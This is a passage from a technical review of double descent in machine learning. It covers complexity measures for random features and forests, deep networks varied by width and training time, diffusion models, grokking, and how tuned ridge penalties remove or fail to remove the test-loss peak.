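The complexity is 0 if all inputs have parallel feature vectors, because the model must treat them alike. It is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, because the prediction at one input doesn't restrict the prediction at another. A ridge penalty doesn't change this number, since it affects the fitted function (which Allerbo and Schön call function complexity) and not what the model could represent (model complexity).

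For a tree, the similarity of two inputs is 1 if they share a leaf and 0 if they do not, so the complexity is the share of pairs in different leaves. A forest averages its trees' similarities before squaring them. Suppose two inputs share a leaf in only one of two trees. Their squared similarity is 1 in that tree and 0 in the other, an average of ½. Their similarity in the forest is ½, and its square is ¼. This pair therefore contributes 1 − ½ = ½ to the complexity of a single tree on average, and 1 − ¼ = ¾ to that of the forest. A theorem in the paper shows that, in general, adding trees raises the complexity by an amount that depends on how much the trees differ.

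Allerbo and Schön then repeated the 2019 experiments, with 10,000 training examples for forests and 1,000 for the other models. For random Fourier features and forests, complexity rose along the whole original axis, so the second descent remained when they plotted test loss against complexity. For random features, the rise past the threshold must be very small. Adding features makes two inputs less likely to look similar by chance, but with N features chance contributes only about 1/N to the squared similarity, or 0.001 at 1,000 features. The models stay in the same order along the complexity axis but are squeezed together at its right-hand end.

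The three papers reach different conclusions about forests because they measure complexity differently. Adding trees lowers the effective number of parameters, leaves the average Rademacher complexity roughly unchanged, and raises the feature-based complexity. Test loss falls in all three papers. Whether that fall counts as a second descent *in complexity* depends on the measure, so experiments on test loss can't settle the question.

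Other measures differ in the same way. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses effective dimensionality, which reflects the number of parameter directions that the data strongly determine, and describes it as rising up to the threshold and then falling, as test error does. Curth and colleagues point out that in linear regression without a ridge penalty, a measure of this type stays at n past the threshold, so it cannot explain the second descent there.

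### The change of initialisation in the network experiment

The 2019 paper also tested networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, test loss peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class. Small networks are hard to train reliably, so Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and used random weights above it.

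Allerbo and Schön copied this procedure on a smaller scale and found that the second descent began exactly where the initialisation changed. Because a network's features change during training, they average its complexity over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more. By this measure, the randomly initialised networks were less complex than the smaller networks before them, and the double descent disappeared. They suspect the original MNIST result may be an artefact of the change in initialisation.

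The change of initialisation may well have sharpened the MNIST curve, but two experiments that showed double descent without it count against it as a full explanation. Belkin and colleagues had already run the MNIST experiment with random initialisation at every size. The results varied much more from run to run, but they describe the double descent as "still clearly discernible". When Allerbo and Schön trained networks to tell cats from dogs with the same random initialisation throughout, test loss also showed a double descent in the number of hidden units. The double descent vanished only when they plotted test loss against their complexity measure.

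Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep learning out of their study. Their effective number of parameters can be computed only when predictions are explicit weighted sums of the training labels, and a trained network's predictions are not readily written that way. They leave open whether the parameter count of a network also combines two ways of adding parameters.

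## Deep networks as width and training data grow

Most of the evidence for double descent in deep networks comes from *Deep Double Descent*. In its main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues enlarged each network only by widening all its layers in proportion. They started every network from fresh random weights, so their results don't depend on the change of initialisation that complicates the earlier MNIST experiment.

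### Image classifiers of increasing width

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and its width is the number of filters in each layer. The experiments used ResNet18, a common 18-layer design with shortcut connections between layers, and a plain five-layer network. In both, successive stages have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, so the parameter count grows roughly as k². The standard ResNet18 has k = 64. With k = 64, the five-layer network has about 1.56 million parameters and can classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

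The training sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Between 0 and 20% of the labels were wrong. Training used no weight decay. The ResNets were trained for 4,000 passes through the data with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Most of the small networks were trained for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step.

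Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on ResNets with 20% label noise in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Test error reached its first low point at width k = 4 and peaked at k = 10, about where the networks began to fit the whole training set. It fell at every larger width. A ResNet18 with k = 10 has about a fortieth of the standard network's parameters, so the standard network is far past the peak on this dataset.

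More label noise made the peak higher and moved it to wider networks. Without added noise, the outcome depended on the task and the training method:

| Task | Network and training | Added label noise | Peak as width grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | no, a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 5–20% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | small network, SGD | none | no |
| CIFAR-10 | small network, SGD | 10–20% | yes |
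| CIFAR-10 | small network, Adam, no augmentation | none | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 0–20% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | small network, SGD, no augmentation | none | yes |
| Translation | transformer, Adam | none | yes |

Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. Hubinger (2019), in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, called double descent "a highly universal phenomenon in modern deep learning", but the clean CIFAR-10 runs were already exceptions. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found only a very small peak on MNIST without added noise, and suggested that it comes from labelling mistakes in MNIST itself.

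Bias and variance explain how the same networks can give either a plateau or a peak in test loss. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that measured bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. If the hump in variance is small, the falling bias outweighs it and test loss keeps falling. Label noise enlarges the hump until it appears in the test loss.

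Nakkiran and colleagues think random labels matter only because they make a task harder for the network to represent. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, a perfect classifier would exist, but the network would do no better than with random labels, and the researchers expect the same peak. This would fit the results on CIFAR-100, the harder of the two datasets, which gave a peak with clean labels. It also agrees with the regression results, where a missing feature acted just like noise.

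### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues call the capacity of a whole training procedure its effective model complexity. For a procedure T and a tolerance ε, it is

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n random examples is at most ε.

The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. Their hypothesis compares this number with the actual number of training examples, n:

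- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change that raises it lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises it also lowers test error.
- If EMC is close to n, a change that raises it may lower or raise test error.

The hypothesis predicts that making the training set harder to fit will move the peak to larger models. Label noise, augmentation and extra examples all moved it this way. Capacity measures that do not depend on the true labels, such as Rademacher complexity, cannot explain the shift with label noise, because label noise does not change them.

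Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured effective model complexity directly. They trained a network on a small sample, checked that it classified every example correctly, and started again with a larger sample until it failed. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training loss, because a network stopped too early would look less flexible than it is. On a synthetic set of 20 million images, convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. Fully connected networks fitted fewer images than they had parameters, even with correct labels.

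The parameter count is a poor guide to where the peak will be. In Cheng and Spiegel's random-label experiment, the peak came at k = 14, where the small convolutional network has about 76,000 parameters for 50,000 images. Under the rule that matched the MNIST peak, one parameter for each combination of image and class, it would have come at 500,000 parameters.

The definition is still loose in ways that affect the hypothesis. Nakkiran and colleagues set the tolerated training error, ε, to 0.1 and say they have no principled way to choose it. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found little difference between requiring a network to fit 100% of the training examples and requiring 98%, but a tolerance of 10% can matter when labels are noisy. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a network that learned the true classes perfectly and fitted none of the wrong labels would have a training error of 10%, so it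 would count as able to fit any amount of data.

The third case is even less specific because it allows test error to peak, level off or fall steadily. The hypothesis also does not define the width of the region where this case applies, so only a rise in test error well away from the threshold could be evidence against the hypothesis.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that test loss rose again at large widths when there was enough label noise relative to the size of the training set. They call this the "final ascent". It appeared in small networks on MNIST and in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sometimes with only 20% noise, and in a larger network trained on car photographs with naturally occurring label errors. More training data reduced the effect.

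Their theory attributes it to variance. In ridge regression on p random features of d-dimensional inputs, with many more examples (n) than features, their formula for the variance due to label noise reduces to κ·min(p/d, 1) without a ridge penalty, where κ is the noise variance divided by n/d. This variance stops growing at p = d. With a modest penalty, the formula gives 0.71κ at p = d, 0.91κ at 2d and 0.99κ at 10d. If κ is large, this slow growth outweighs any remaining benefit of extra width. The theory covers models too small to fit their training data, so the evidence against the hypothesis comes from the network experiments, which are enough to show that the second claim, taken literally, is too strong.

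### When more training data raises the test loss

Adding training examples raises their number, n, but does not change the procedure's effective model complexity, which is compared with n. A network that can fit at most 18,000 examples is well past the threshold when trained on 4,000 but right at it when trained on 18,000, so its test loss may be higher despite the extra data.

Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in German-to-English translation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, without adding label noise. They varied model size by changing the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each word or word piece. The test-loss curve for 18,000 sentences was generally lower than the one for 4,000, but its peak was at a larger model size. For some mid-sized transformers,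 this shift outweighed the general improvement, so training on 4.5 times as much data increased the test loss.

On CIFAR-10 with label noise, the two effects roughly cancelled for small convolutional networks over a range of widths. Training on two or even four times as many images did not improve these networks, but it did improve much narrower and much wider ones.

All these networks were trained for a fixed, long time. When Nakkiran and colleagues instead stopped each translation model at its best point, the larger dataset always gave the lower test loss. They know of no setting in which more data hurts under ideal stopping, but they also know of no reason why it couldn't happen. A peak as *width* grows can remain under ideal stopping, as it did for ResNets on clean CIFAR-100.

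### Diffusion models

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) looked for the double descent peak in networks that generate images, in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed into an image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training is therefore a regression in which the added noise is the label. Unlike in an ordinary regression, each image can be used many times with different noise, so n images with m noise samples each give nm noisy images to fit.

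The main experiment used 2,048 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, with eight noise samples each. The networks were U-Nets, which shrink an image in stages and then restore its size. They ranged from 29,000 to 240 million parameters. As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of pixel values to predict, 2,048 × 8 × 1,024, or about 17 million.

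After the peak, however, test loss stayed above its first minimum. Without regularisation, the best network was one of the small ones.

A solvable random-feature model shows how this depends on m. With p random features, test loss falls until p is about n, rises to a peak at p = nm, and then falls to a plateau. When m = 1, which is ordinary regression, the loss past the peak drops below its first minimum. Raising m moves the peak to larger models and increases the loss beyond it, and the second descent is visibly worse even at m = 2. As m goes to infinity, the peak disappears, leaving a single minimum at a small model size.

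A toy example suggests why test loss remains so high after the second descent. Suppose each "image" is a single number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, but the training set contains only 0 and 1. If the model receives a noisy value of 0.4, with noise of typical size 0.1, the best estimate of the original is about 0.4. But a model that has learned the training set perfectly outputs almost exactly 0, because 0 is the nearest training image. With more noise samples per image, the model learns this rule more precisely.

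Urfin and colleagues found the same thing in the bias and variance. Past the peak, variance fell as it does in classifiers, but bias in the random-feature model kept growing because training moved the model towards a function that memorises the training images. In the U-Nets, bias also rose before the peak and ended high.

Diffusion models usually train with fresh noise on every pass, so a standard model on CIFAR-10 sees each image with about 2,000 different noise samples (m ≈ 2,000). If the peak in test loss stayed where the number of parameters equals the number of predicted values, it would come at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect this rule to hold in general, but their results make it likely that typical diffusion models are on the rising part of the curve, where a plot of test loss against model size looks like a U.

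This fits poorly with the critical-region hypothesis. In the random-feature model, the rise starts at p = n and the threshold is at p = nm, so at m = 2,000 the region would have to include models 2,000 times smaller than the threshold. The hypothesis was about predicting labels, so one could argue that it doesn't cover diffusion models. If it does, "sufficiently smaller" has to mean something very different for them than for image classifiers.

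The experiments cover one dataset and models much smaller than the best current ones. They also don't imply that large diffusion models are a mistake, because when training stopped at the lowest test loss, the peak vanished and the loss fell steadily as the U-Nets grew. A separate measure of image quality, which compares generated images with real ones, still showed double descent.

### The cost of relying on one network

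Cheng and Spiegel approach the peak in classifiers through data compression. A model that gives probability q to an outcome can encode it in a message of length log(1/q), so average cross-entropy on test data is a code length, and excess test loss is the extra length compared with the best possible code. They prove that this excess is at most the sum of four terms:

1. *Approximation and shift:* the change in the fitted network's excess loss if the closest data source that the network can represent takes the place of the true one.
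2. *Batch regret:* the lowest worst-case loss that any predictor can guarantee when it doesn't know which of the network's possible functions produced the data.
3. *Prior cost:* the additional worst-case loss of a Bayesian ensemble that starts from a particular prior, meaning a particular weighting of the possible networks.
4. *The gap between one network and the ensemble:* the most that can be lost by using the single best-fitting network.

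Batch regret cannot fall as width increases if a wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so it can't produce a second descent. Random labels remove the first term, because a network with zeros in its last layer already gives each of the ten classes the correct probability, 0.1. In the random-label experiment, the single networks' loss of 8.66 means that they typically gave the actual label a probability of about 0.0002 rather than 0.1. If the ensemble were an exact sample of plausible networks, the fourth term would be at least 6.36, the gap between that loss and the ensemble's.

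Choosing one network can give a higher expected loss than averaging the predictions of several. Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, but one gives a new image a 95% chance of being a cat and the other gives it 5%. If the true chance is 50%, either network has an expected loss of 1.52. The average of their predictions is 50%, which has a loss of 0.69.

The experiment's ensemble came from a noisy version of gradient descent that moves among plausible networks, and it also had no pronounced peak at 20% label noise. Averaging ordinary SGD networks had a similar but weaker effect. At 20% noise, the error of the average fell steadily with width once it included at least 32 networks. With random labels, averaging 16 networks reduced the peak but did not remove it. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found that averaging the votes of five networks helped most near the threshold.

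This account of the peak does not explain the second descent, because the bound gives no reason for the gap to close as networks widen, and Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the second and third terms. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points to a different kind of compression. Past the peak, larger networks fit the training data about equally well, but the trained networks themselves can be more compressible.

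Separately trained networks also agree more as they get wider, so averaging them helps less. Somepalli and colleagues plotted the classes that ResNets assign to blends of three images. With label noise, the plots at width k = 10 broke up into many small regions that differed between training runs. By k = 20 the plots were smoother, and very wide networks gave nearly the same plot each time. Umar and colleagues compared the hidden layers of networks trained from different random weights, checking whether images close together in one network were also close together in the other. The match was worst near the peak in test error and became almost perfect in very wide networks. With noisy labels, however, the final outputs of even very wide networks still disagreed.

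## Deep networks as training continues

Double descent over the course of training, in one network with fixed training data, is called epoch-wise double descent. An epoch is one pass through the training set. The leading explanation is that a network learns different things at different speeds, and that the error from each follows its own U-curve.

### Small, medium and large networks

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of three sizes on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% label noise:

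- In the small network, which could not fit its training set, test error fell throughout.
- In the medium network, which could only just fit it by the end, test error followed a U, so it was best to stop early.
- In the large network, test error fell, rose around the time the network came to fit the training data, and then fell again.

They explain this through effective model complexity, which grows with training time. A large network starts below the interpolation threshold and crosses it during training. A medium network ends near the threshold, and a small one never reaches it. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) supports this account. In its experiments on convolutional networks, also with 20% label noise, the second descent over epochs appeared only in networks wider than the threshold width.

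However, crossing the threshold does not always produce a peak. Without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found no double descent over epochs in any setting they checked, including several that had a peak as width grew.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much label noise is needed to produce epochwise double descent. They trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels, averaging ten runs for each combination of width and noise level. Narrow networks had little or no peak at any noise level. In wide networks, a small peak emerged at 2.5% noise and became strong above that.

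At the standard width, when 2.5–5% of the labels were wrong, test error was lowest at the end of training. At 10%, it was lowest at the first minimum, so early stopping was better. Nakkiran and colleagues found a case with 10% noise in which the end of training was better, but they used a different optimiser. The noise level at which early stopping becomes better probably depends on details such as the optimiser.

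### A sum of U-curves

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive the effect in linear regression. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, and there are many more training examples, n, than features. Feature i has variance aᵢ, true weight βᵢ and step size ηᵢ, and the label noise has variance σ². Each training step closes a fraction ηᵢaᵢ of the gap between a weight and its final value. After t steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is

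qᵢ = (1 − ηᵢaᵢ)ᵗ,

and the excess test loss is approximately the sum over all features of

Uᵢ(t) = aᵢβᵢ²qᵢ² + (σ²/n)(1 − qᵢ)².

The first term is bias, which comes from signal the model has not yet learned and only falls. The second is variance, which comes from noise the model has already fitted; it only rises, and together the two terms form a U. If all features have the same step size, the model learns high-variance features quickly and low-variance ones slowly, so their U-curves reach their minima at different times.

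Suppose there are two features and σ²/n = 1. The fast feature has a signal aᵢβᵢ² of 1 and closes 10% of its gap at each step. The slow feature has a signal of 3 and closes 0.1%.

| Training step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| 34 | 0.95 | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| 1,386 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By step 7, the model has learned about half of the fast feature's weight, and further training on that feature adds more noise than signal. It has hardly begun to learn the slow feature, so the total test loss rises until step 34, when the gains from learning the slow feature begin to outweigh the harm from overtraining the fast one. Much later, the slow feature's contribution to the loss passes its minimum, and the total slowly rises again.

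With σ²/n = 0.1, there is no peak. The fast feature's loss rises by only 0.009 after its minimum, and the slow feature's loss falls quickly enough to outweigh that rise at every step. So in this example, as in the ResNets, a peak requires enough noise.

Adjusting the step sizes can also remove the peak. If the fast feature closes 9.4% of its gap at each step and the slow one 18%, both reach their minimum at step 7. The total loss then follows a single U with a minimum of 1.25, compared with 1.75 before. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that aligning the minima this way gives the lowest loss that early stopping can achieve.

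This kind of double descent does not depend on an interpolation threshold, because a regression with far more examples than features cannot fit noisy labels exactly. It would also appear in a plot of test loss against weight norm, because the norm on average grows steadily during this training.

### Changing the speed of different layers

The parts of a network that learn at different speeds may be whole layers. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Heckel and Yilmaz prove an upper bound on test error made of similar rising and falling terms. They also simulated such a network on data without label noise. With a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁵ in both layers, test loss had a double descent. Reducing the output layer's step size to 10⁻⁶ removed the peak and lowered the loss. Double descent can therefore occur without label noise, although the image classifiers needed it.

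They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, their analysis indicated that the last layer learned much faster than the convolutional layers. Using a smaller step size for that layer removed the peak and gave a better result with early stopping. In a ResNet18, using smaller step sizes in the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

In the same study, the convolutional network's variance rose throughout training, whereas it rises and then falls as width grows. The two kinds of double descent therefore seem to have different causes, although their curves look alike.

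Stephenson and Lee proposed a linear model in which noise affects only the feature directions that training learns quickly. In the model, the second descent comes from learning the slower, noise-free directions. To test this, they removed the finer detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 principal components with the most variation. The peak vanished and test error got worse, as one would expect if the missing detail was slow to learn but useful.

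They also removed the peak without this drawback. At different points in training, they replaced the last layer's weights with their fully trained values, which they calculated with a formula. With label noise of up to 40%, this gave a lower test error than standard training. Without noise, it made no difference.

Slowing the last layer down removes the peak, and so does jumping straight to the end of its training. Both results fit the idea that the peak depends on timing, but they do not show which layer is responsible. The formula may also help because it amounts to a least-squares fit of 512 features to 50,000 images, which leaves the last layer little room to memorise wrong labels by itself.

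This result shows that a network can cross the threshold during training without a peak in test error, even with noisy labels. Stephenson and Lee call it a counterexample to the hypothesis based on effective model complexity, but that is too strong because the hypothesis allows test error to fall steadily near the threshold.

### Correct and incorrect labels inside the network

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed correctly and incorrectly labelled images separately. They trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, with 30% label noise. Only the deepest network had a double descent in test loss, and its training had three phases:

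1. Until about epoch 100, it learned only the correctly labelled images.
2. Between epochs 100 and 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose.
3. After epoch 7,000, when it fitted both groups well, test loss fell again.

The two shallower networks trained for a million epochs and eventually fit both groups about as well, but had no second descent. Test loss rose and did not recover in the network with two hidden layers, and never rose in the one with four. Kubo and colleagues describe this as consistent with the 2019 results for small, medium and large networks, but only the largest network matches, because in 2019 test error fell steadily in the smallest network and followed a U-shaped curve in the medium one.

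A network has to process a mislabelled picture of a frog differently from other frogs if it is to fit the wrong label without misclassifying the others. Kubo and colleagues looked for this difference by averaging each hidden layer's activity separately over the correctly labelled frogs and the mislabelled ones. They compared the two averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and did the same for every class.

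The similarity fell as the networks learned the wrong labels, most in the layers nearest the output. In the deepest network, the decline began around epoch 1,000, well before the second descent. Test images that this network classified correctly produced activity close to that of correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images produced activity closer to that of mislabelled ones. Some of that pattern is expected, because the comparison grouped test images by whether the network classified them correctly.

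Separation alone cannot explain the second descent, since the network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well but did not have one. Kubo and colleagues suggest that a single neuron also plays a part. In the deepest network's second hidden layer, one neuron's activity began to grow at about epoch 7,000 and eventually exceeded ten times the typical level in that layer. They propose that this neuron helps the network to represent the images compactly, leaving more capacity for memorising wrong labels. But such neurons also appeared late in training in the other two networks, neither of which had a second descent, and the researchers did not test what happens if the neuron is removed.

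In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network at its last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, called the representation, and the last layer, the readout, turns those features into class scores. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 0%, 10% or 20% label noise. At points during training, they froze the features and trained a new last layer on them, called a linear probe, with strong weight decay. If the probe does better than the network, the network's own last layer uses the features poorly.

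With label noise, the probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network did, on both training and test images. Chou and colleagues also found that the features got worse while test accuracy was falling. The features' critical dimension rose, which means that the classes became more entangled. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly reduce the features and still have an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. Without label noise, the double descent, the probe's advantage and the rise in critical dimension all disappeared.

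Chou and colleagues conclude that double descent here results from an unusual way of training. That is reasonable when 20% of the labels are wrong, but Stephenson and Lee saw the effect begin at 2.5%, a level that a real dataset could plausibly contain. Chou and colleagues' account also explains the rise in test error better than the recovery. During the recovery, the features became more closely aligned with the noisy labels than with the clean ones, which does not explain why test accuracy improved.

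### Grokking and learning speeds

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly while its test accuracy stays near chance. Test accuracy rises only much later, often to nearly 100%. The standard examples are small arithmetic tasks, such as division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent over epochs are the same process. They model a network as a set of patterns, or ways of getting answers right:

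- a *heuristic*, which is quick to learn and works on new examples;
- an *overfitting pattern*, which takes a little longer and works badly on new examples;
- a *slow pattern*, which works well on new examples and takes precedence once the network has learned it.

The probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t is

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))).

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at γᵢ, the largest share of examples that the pattern can cover. The constants bᵢ and αᵢ set when the network learns the pattern and how quickly. Training accuracy is the probability that at least one pattern works. Test accuracy also depends on each pattern's fixed success rate on new examples. When several patterns apply, the model averages their success rates, unless one of them is the slow pattern, in which case the model uses only the slow pattern's rate.

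Suppose the overfitting pattern eventually covers every training example but never works on new ones, while the other two always do. Changing only the γ values of the heuristic and the slow pattern then gives either curve:

| | Heuristic γ | Slow γ | Test accuracy with heuristic | After overfitting | After slow pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% | 30% | 79% |
| Grokking | 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 100% |

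In this model, double descent occurs when there is a useful heuristic and the slowly learned pattern covers only some of the examples, while grokking occurs when there is almost no useful heuristic and the slowly learned pattern solves the whole task.

The model shows that one set of equations can produce both curves, but Davies and colleagues assume much of what needs explaining. They specify that the slow pattern is better and takes precedence. Without that rule, final test accuracy in the grokking example would be about 50%.

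They also claim that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. This allows a stronger test, because if they are right, grokking should also appear as models grow. They trained transformers with different embedding dimensions on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. As the models grew, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which they could fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy improved only in models larger than needed to fit the training set.

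Davies and colleagues also found that, early in the arithmetic task, the network learns the heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. As the network starts to memorise, its accuracy on the remaining examples drops below chance. The run therefore looks like grokking when accuracy is plotted and like double descent when loss is plotted.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, report a similar match in timing. They trained transformers on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. In both tasks, the second descent in test error began at about the same step as grokking, roughly step 5,000 for division and step 100,000 for permutations. Because both were measured on the same network and the same test data in each task, the match is only weak evidence that grokking and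 the double descent of image classifiers have a common cause.

Grokking and double descent also differ. The arithmetic tasks have no wrong labels, whereas the image classifiers needed some before a peak appeared. Davies and colleagues note that weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, but that in work on double descent it can stop a network from learning the slower features. *Omnigrok* (2022) explains grokking through weight norm instead of how fast a network learns different features.

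Chou and colleagues studied grokking in three artificial tasks, including modular addition, and their measurements also point to a difference inside the networks. On test inputs, roughly 5–50% of the total fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy rose. So in grokking the features were improving while test accuracy was still poor, whereas in the noisy image classifier they got worse as test accuracy fell.

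## Varying the strength of regularisation

A ridge penalty of the right strength λ can remove the peak in test loss that otherwise appears as a model or its training set grows. But test loss can also go through a double descent when only λ changes and the model and data stay fixed. Whether it does depends largely on how much the variances of the input features differ.

### The best λ for features of equal variance

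Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, return to linear regression on d independent features of variance 1, with Gaussian inputs and noise. They prove that the λ with the lowest expected test loss is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²,

whatever the number of examples n, and that with this λ an extra example never raises the expected test loss. The result holds for every n, d, σ and β, and doesn't rely on n and d being large.

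In the earlier problem with 500 features, ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, the best λ is 50. The large-size formula for ridge regression that Hastie and colleagues derive gives these excess test losses:

| Examples n | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 5.98 | 5.74 |
| 342 | 5.32 | 5.24 | 4.42 |
| 450 | 10 | 7.69 | 3.16 |
| 500 | infinite | 10.9 | 2.70 |
| 550 | 10 | 7.27 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

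A penalty of λ = 1 makes the peak in test loss finite but leaves it in place. With λ = 50 there is no peak. The penalty makes much less difference far from the interpolation threshold.

The proof works through the singular values sᵢ of the training inputs. For any λ, the excess test loss is the expected value of

Σ (‖β‖²λ²/d + σ²sᵢ²)/(sᵢ² + λ)²,

summed over all d directions, with sᵢ = 0 for directions that the training inputs do not span. The first part of each term is bias from shrinking the weights, and the second is variance from label noise. At the best λ, each term simplifies to σ²/(sᵢ² + λ). An extra example can raise the singular values, taken in order of size, but cannot lower any of them, so no term can grow.

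Without a penalty, a small nonzero sᵢ can amplify the label noise without limit. The best penalty limits what each direction can add to the expected loss to σ²/λ = ‖β‖²/d, the amount it would add if its weight were zero.

The value of λ doesn't have to be exact. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that any λ above the best value also prevents the rise, and they calculate that half the best value (25 in this example) is enough. An overly large λ still reduces accuracy.

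### Larger models with a tuned penalty

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar theorem for model size. In their setting, the inputs have p features, and a model of size d is trained on d random combinations of them. With the best λ for each size, a larger model is never worse on average. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) derives the same pattern for random features, where the test loss of an optimally tuned model falls with both the number of examples and the number of features.

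In both results, each new feature is another random draw, as useful on average as the ones before it. If later features are less useful, tuning λ can remove the peak but still leave the loss rising as more features are added. In the earlier problem with 500 examples, added features captured the signal at a diminishing rate. By the same formulas, choosing the best λ at each size lowers the loss from 8.87 to 7.76 with 125 features, from 36.7 to 6.18 with 450, and from 7.67 to 6.76 with 1,000. The loss then follows a U-shaped curve instead of double descent, with a minimum of about 6.16 near 500 features, which was the worst possible size without a penalty.

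Hastie and colleagues found such a minimum near the threshold in a similar example, and it moved closer to the threshold as the signal-to-noise ratio rose. The loss rises again because ridge regularisation penalises all features equally, so shrinking the weak late features also shrinks the useful early ones.

### Unequal variances

When features have different variances, the best λ usually changes with n. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated a regression with 15 features of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, with nearly all the signal in the low-variance group. Without a penalty, test loss peaked twice as examples were added, near n = 15 and n = 30. With the best λ for each n, it fell throughout. They conjectured that test loss with the best λ always falls as examples are added if the inputs are Gaussian and the noise has constant strength.

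Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved a version of the conjecture for large n and d, holding the ratio of signal to noise fixed. Their result allows very general inputs and labels, including labels that are not a linear function of the features plus noise. It takes an indirect route:

1. Take a random subset of k training examples, compute its minimum-norm fit, and average such fits over all subsets of that size. In the limit, the average predicts like ridge regression on the full dataset with a particular λ.
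2. For a fixed k, more data means more subsets to average over, which cannot raise the loss.
3. The best choice of k therefore has a loss that never rises with more data. The best ridge penalty has the same loss as the best k, so it shares this property.

For n examples and d features of equal variance, averaging fits on k examples each corresponds to a penalty of λ = (d/k − 1)(n − k). With 500 examples and 500 features, λ = 50 corresponds to fits on about 365 examples each. Each fit is well away from the threshold, and averaging removes much of the remaining variance.

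*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data. It also shows that the result is not guaranteed to hold when the penalty is badly tuned.

### A case where tuning fails

Kasy (2026) states flatly in the lecture slides *Double descent in linear models* that there is no double descent with proper regularisation and tuning. This is a good rule of thumb, but Nakkiran and colleagues had already found an exception to the claim that more data never hurts a tuned model.

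In their counterexample, the input is (1, 0) with probability 0.98, and the label is then 1. With probability 0.02 the input is (0, 1), and the label is 20 or −20 at random. The best weights are (1, 0), since the second feature brings only noise. When the training set grows from one example to two, the best λ rises from about 0.167 to about 0.643, and the excess test loss at the best λ rises from 0.157 to 0.179.

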